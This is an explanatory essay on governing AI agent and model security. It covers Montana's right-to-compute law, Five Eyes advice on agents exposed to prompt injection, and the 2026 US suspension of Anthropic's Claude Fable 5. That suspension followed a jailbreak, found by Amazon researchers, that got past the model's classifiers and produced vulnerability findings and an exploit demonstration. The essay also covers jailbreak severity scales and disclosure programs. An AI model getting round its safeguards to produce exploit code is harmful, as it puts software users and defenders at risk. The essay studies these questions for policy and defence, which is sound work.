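Montana took the opposite approach in 2025 with the first state "right to compute" law. It protects people's ability to own and use computing resources for lawful purposes. If a state or local government restriction on that ability infringes fundamental rights, it must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. This resembles the test American courts apply to laws that restrict free speech, under which the government has the burden of proof. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts conservative model laws, has promoted a similar bill to other states.

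Suppose Montana barred companies from letting agents make payments until they had shown that the agents resist prompt injection. If a company challenged the rule under this law, the state would have to justify it. If the evidence put the yearly chance of compromise anywhere between 0.1% and 10%, the state might be unable to show that a ban was necessary. It could more easily defend a narrower rule, such as requiring a second approval for large payments.

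Montana's law includes some safety provisions. It counts protecting the public from fraud as a compelling interest, and it requires anyone who uses AI to control critical infrastructure to write a risk management policy. But the policy comes after deployment, so an operator doesn't have to show that the system is secure before switching it on. The law's protection for companies is also limited, because it does not bind the federal government and a later Montana legislature can change it.

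### Advice from the security agencies

The Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners took the most cautious official position on agents in guidance published on May 1, 2026. They recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since removing the task or automating it some other way may be safer.

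Their reason is partly that current security tests for agents can give different results after small changes in wording or from one scenario to another, and don't fully reflect real conditions. The agencies say these problems can make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". This describes the methods available in 2026 and doesn't rule out better ones. Until methods and standards mature, organizations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and prioritize containing and reversing mistakes over efficiency.

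The agencies recommend giving an agent more access in stages and using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or withdraw it. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of their advice, because if reliable validation is nearly impossible, a good test result is weak support for expanding access. The staged approach makes more sense if the tests mainly check the controls around the agent, for example whether the payment tool enforces its limit and whether staff notice a fake payment.

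Taken literally, the advice would keep the procurement agent away from both payments and confidential contracts. The agencies don't say how large a potential loss a low-risk task can carry, so the company could argue that strict caps make small payments acceptable. The company would have a harder time arguing that the contracts are non-sensitive. An agent that sorted public catalogues and left every purchase to an employee would easily fit the guidance.

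The guidance is not law and creates no penalties. It describes itself as general material, not legal advice. After a theft, however, a vendor suing a company for negligence could cite the guidance as evidence that the danger was well known and that reasonable precautions existed. The company would then have to explain why it had given the agent access that five governments' security agencies had advised against.

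The advice could also become binding through contracts. Crowell & Moring think it may influence the cybersecurity requirements that the US Department of Defense is preparing for the AI it buys. A separate clause proposed for federal AI contracts would require suppliers to keep logs and other evidence for at least 90 days after a security incident involving government data. For an agent, those logs would need to record which document led to each action. Otherwise they might show only that a trusted agent had approved the payment, as in the agencies' procurement scenario.

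## What did the suspension of Claude Fable 5 reveal about the standard of proof?

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to restrict an AI model for the first time. It restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in response to a reported jailbreak. No law specified how well a model had to resist jailbreaks, so Anthropic and the government argued about the standard after the government had already acted.

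### Eighteen days offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. It has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to a small group of vetted partners because of its hacking ability. Fable had extra safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. In the launch system card, Anthropic called breaking the cybersecurity safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

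Within two days, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way past them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to the Treasury secretary. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also contacted officials.

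The next afternoon, according to an Anthropic source, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 p.m., a letter arrived from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license before any foreign national could use either model, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone.

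On June 26 Lutnick let approved American organizations use Mythos 5 again. He withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

### The evidence on each side

A universal jailbreak gets a model to answer a wide range of prohibited requests, whereas a narrow one works only for specific requests. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private firms and its own staff had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. More than 1,000 of those hours were in a program that rewards outsiders for finding flaws, according to The Hacker News (2026).

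Anthropic also said that someone would probably find universal jailbreaks eventually, and that perfect resistance was probably impossible for any provider. The UK government had reported that every system its institute tested "remains vulnerable to some form of bypass". Those results support Anthropic's view better than Vassilev's theorem does, because the theorem does not show that attackers can find the prompts they need.

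The testing supports a weaker claim than it may seem to. Suppose the testers spent 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, and people of their skill find them at a steady rate. By the $3/n$ rule, the 95% upper limit on that rate is one per 1,000 hours. At that rate, a hundred equally skilled attackers working 40 hours a week could find about four in the first week.

The safeguards still did well by the standards of the time. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that the UK institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. But it also says that the institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable within hours and extended it to longer agentic work within days. Anthropic evidently did not count that jailbreak as universal, so its claim depends partly on how it defines the term.

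The government's public reasons were less specific. Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter did not say which military uses the models would enable. Tom's Hardware reported another reason from Trump adviser David Sacks, who said in a post that a trusted partner had broken through the guardrails separating Fable from Mythos's unrestricted abilities, and that Anthropic's chief executive had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

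In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reports that he attributed such assessments to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic says CAISI later tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose failure led to the order.

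The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Officials already distrusted Anthropic over which foreign companies could use Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's release.

### Whether one failure was enough

Anthropic had said that jailbreaks would be narrow or very expensive to produce, and that monitoring would catch successful attacks quickly. It had not said that nobody could get past the model's safeguards, a claim that a single jailbreak would refute.

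Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin" that makes them more likely to catch everything dangerous. A minor jailbreak gets through the margin without reaching anything harmful, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behavior, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic classified Amazon's finding as minor and described the result as routine defensive work.

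That description is open to question. Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. In July Anthropic listed developing exploits as "high-risk dual use", a category Fable's classifiers are supposed to block. A simple demonstration may be much less dangerous than a working attack, but Fable still did a kind of work that its safeguards were meant to cover.

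A minor failure can also be a sign of worse ones to come. According to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, Amazon's report convinced officials that jailbreaks giving access to dangerous abilities were imminent. One team's success within two days suggests that small bypasses were easy to find. It is weaker evidence about universal jailbreaks, which testers had searched for specifically and at length.

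### Perfection or the other models on sale

Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts in which officials insisted on guardrails nobody could bypass. No known model meets that standard. Anthropic objected that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the same standard applied to everyone.

Anthropic wanted to compare Fable with what people could already do with other models. In its tests, weaker models, including Kimi K2.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and its own Opus 4.8, found the same flaws. All eight models it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Kimi comes from a Chinese company, so withholding Fable would hardly have kept this particular help from Chinese military intelligence.

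Outside experts mostly took Anthropic's side. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

Anthropic's comparison with weaker models covers only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Those models could match the results, but the same technique might still have drawn more from Fable on harder software. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they fell short of Mythos. Anthropic therefore compared what the jailbreak had produced, while the government compared the abilities that the safeguards were supposed to contain. A better test would apply the technique to tasks that only Mythos 5 can do and count how many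 Fable completes.

Another drawback of using other models as the baseline is that some of them are poorly protected. The jailbreak that the UK institute found in GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. If a new model only has to be no more dangerous than what is already available, each poorly protected release lowers the standard for the next. Comparing a model with others is still the right way to decide whether withdrawing it would make anyone safer.

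### Who had to show that the finding mattered

Until June 12, release was allowed by default. A June 2 executive order had asked for a voluntary system under which developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. Anthropic says the government explicitly approved Fable's release, but another source close to the company said only that officials had been told and did not object. A lack of objection would be much weaker evidence than explicit approval that the government considered the model safe.

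Lutnick's letter immediately shifted the burden of proof to Anthropic. The company now had to persuade the government that the jailbreak did not matter, although it said it had received only "verbal evidence" of the problem. Kessler told the House committee that such letters do not need the review by other departments that license applications get.

On June 18, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick for the "standards, criteria, and evidentiary thresholds" behind the decision. In their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026), they also asked whether other public models had the same capability and what would get the controls lifted. A standard of proof would have answered these questions in advance.

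There is a case for acting on thin evidence in an emergency, because the government can restore access to a model, while nobody can take back an attack tool that a criminal has obtained from it. But the suspension also harmed users. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to the model, and some of them used it to find and repair flaws in their own software. A low standard of proof is therefore easier to justify for three days than for eighteen. A law could let the government suspend a model briefly on a credible report, then require officials to reproduce the jailbreak and show what it adds to existing tools. Anthropic had said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set by statute. Its October draft bill would leave the decision to a judge.

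The order's legality is also uncertain. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that someone who sends a prompt and reads the reply never receives the model itself, so treating this as an export is a considerable stretch. It also notes that the rule Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users from particular countries, whereas the order covered nearly all foreign nationals. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on June 23, a week before Lutnick withdrew it.

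### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Someone who kept trying could still get through, so the fix depends on Anthropic's claim that whatever gets through is too vague to help an attacker. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

Anthropic made four commitments to the government:

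- For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it will give officials early access to the model and its safeguards.
- It will investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, report them to the government, and share the new safeguards for testing.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary security standard.

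None of these sets a level of resistance that a model must reach. When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he referred only to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The government had accepted much less than perfection, but another developer could not tell from this how much resistance would be enough. In a post quoted by CyberScoop, former Commerce official Christopher Padilla warned of "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking". Kessler was content to leave some of that uncertainty in place, telling the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the executive order's voluntary process.

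In September, less than three months after the order, Anthropic released Fable 5.1, which lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities. This gave users much of the kind of help that Amazon's researchers had needed a jailbreak to get.

### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

In early July Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It had worked on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0, for findings that are only informative, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. CNAS had proposed its own criteria a few days earlier.

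| Question | Anthropic's draft | CNAS's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| How much does the attacker gain beyond existing tools? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request does it work on? | Breadth | Universality |
| How much effort does an attack still take? | Ease of weaponization | No separate score |
| How easily can others get the technique? | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| Does it work in long conversations and agentic tasks? | No separate score | Depth |

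Anthropic adds up its four scores to get a provisional level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. If the capability gain is zero, however, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is a CJS-0. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw then would have been severe. Today the same jailbreak would score zero, because every security scanner can detect Log4Shell.

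Amazon's finding, as Anthropic describes it, involved no capability gain, so the jailbreak would be a CJS-0. An official who believed that it gave access to Mythos's abilities would score it high. Both sides would have seen exactly where they disagreed if they had used the scale, but it doesn't specify who decides. CNAS would have CAISI and the National Security Agency decide through a standing process, in which they would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variations, and test them on other companies' models. The government would then match its response to the severity, from asking for a repair to cutting off public access.

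A severity scale can also make a developer's claims sound stronger than they are. Anthropic reported in September that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. That statement could be true even if testers had found several jailbreaks one level lower.

### Who hears about jailbreaks

Amazon's warning reached the government because its chief executive was already on the phone with the White House. Most researchers have no such access. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say that many developers offer no official way to report a jailbreak. OpenAI and Anthropic run reward programs for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but participants have to sign broad confidentiality agreements. Anthropic's agreement forbids them to discuss even repaired flaws outside the program without the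 company's consent. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

Developers also grade jailbreak reports themselves, often by criteria they don't publish. They have reasons to grade them low, since a universal jailbreak is embarrassing and a written record of it could help someone sue. This weakens any developer's statement that nobody has found a universal jailbreak, because the developer decides what counts as one and the people who might disagree may have promised to stay silent.

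Anthropic's new, more open reporting program for Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards lets anyone submit a finding without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. It doesn't pay for findings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the more open terms to outside pressure after the suspension, because Anthropic kept its restrictive terms for weapons of mass destruction, where the danger is at least as great.

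Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them by a common standard, notify the government and every affected developer at once, and allow publication after a period for repairs. Software security has had a similar coordinator, CERT/CC, since 1988. Barton-Cooper looks for jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so both have an interest in the proposal. Secrecy is useful while a flaw is still open, because publishing a working jailbreak would also give it to criminals. That justifies delaying publication for weeks or months, but not permanently banning anyone from telling the government or another developer whose model has the same flaw.
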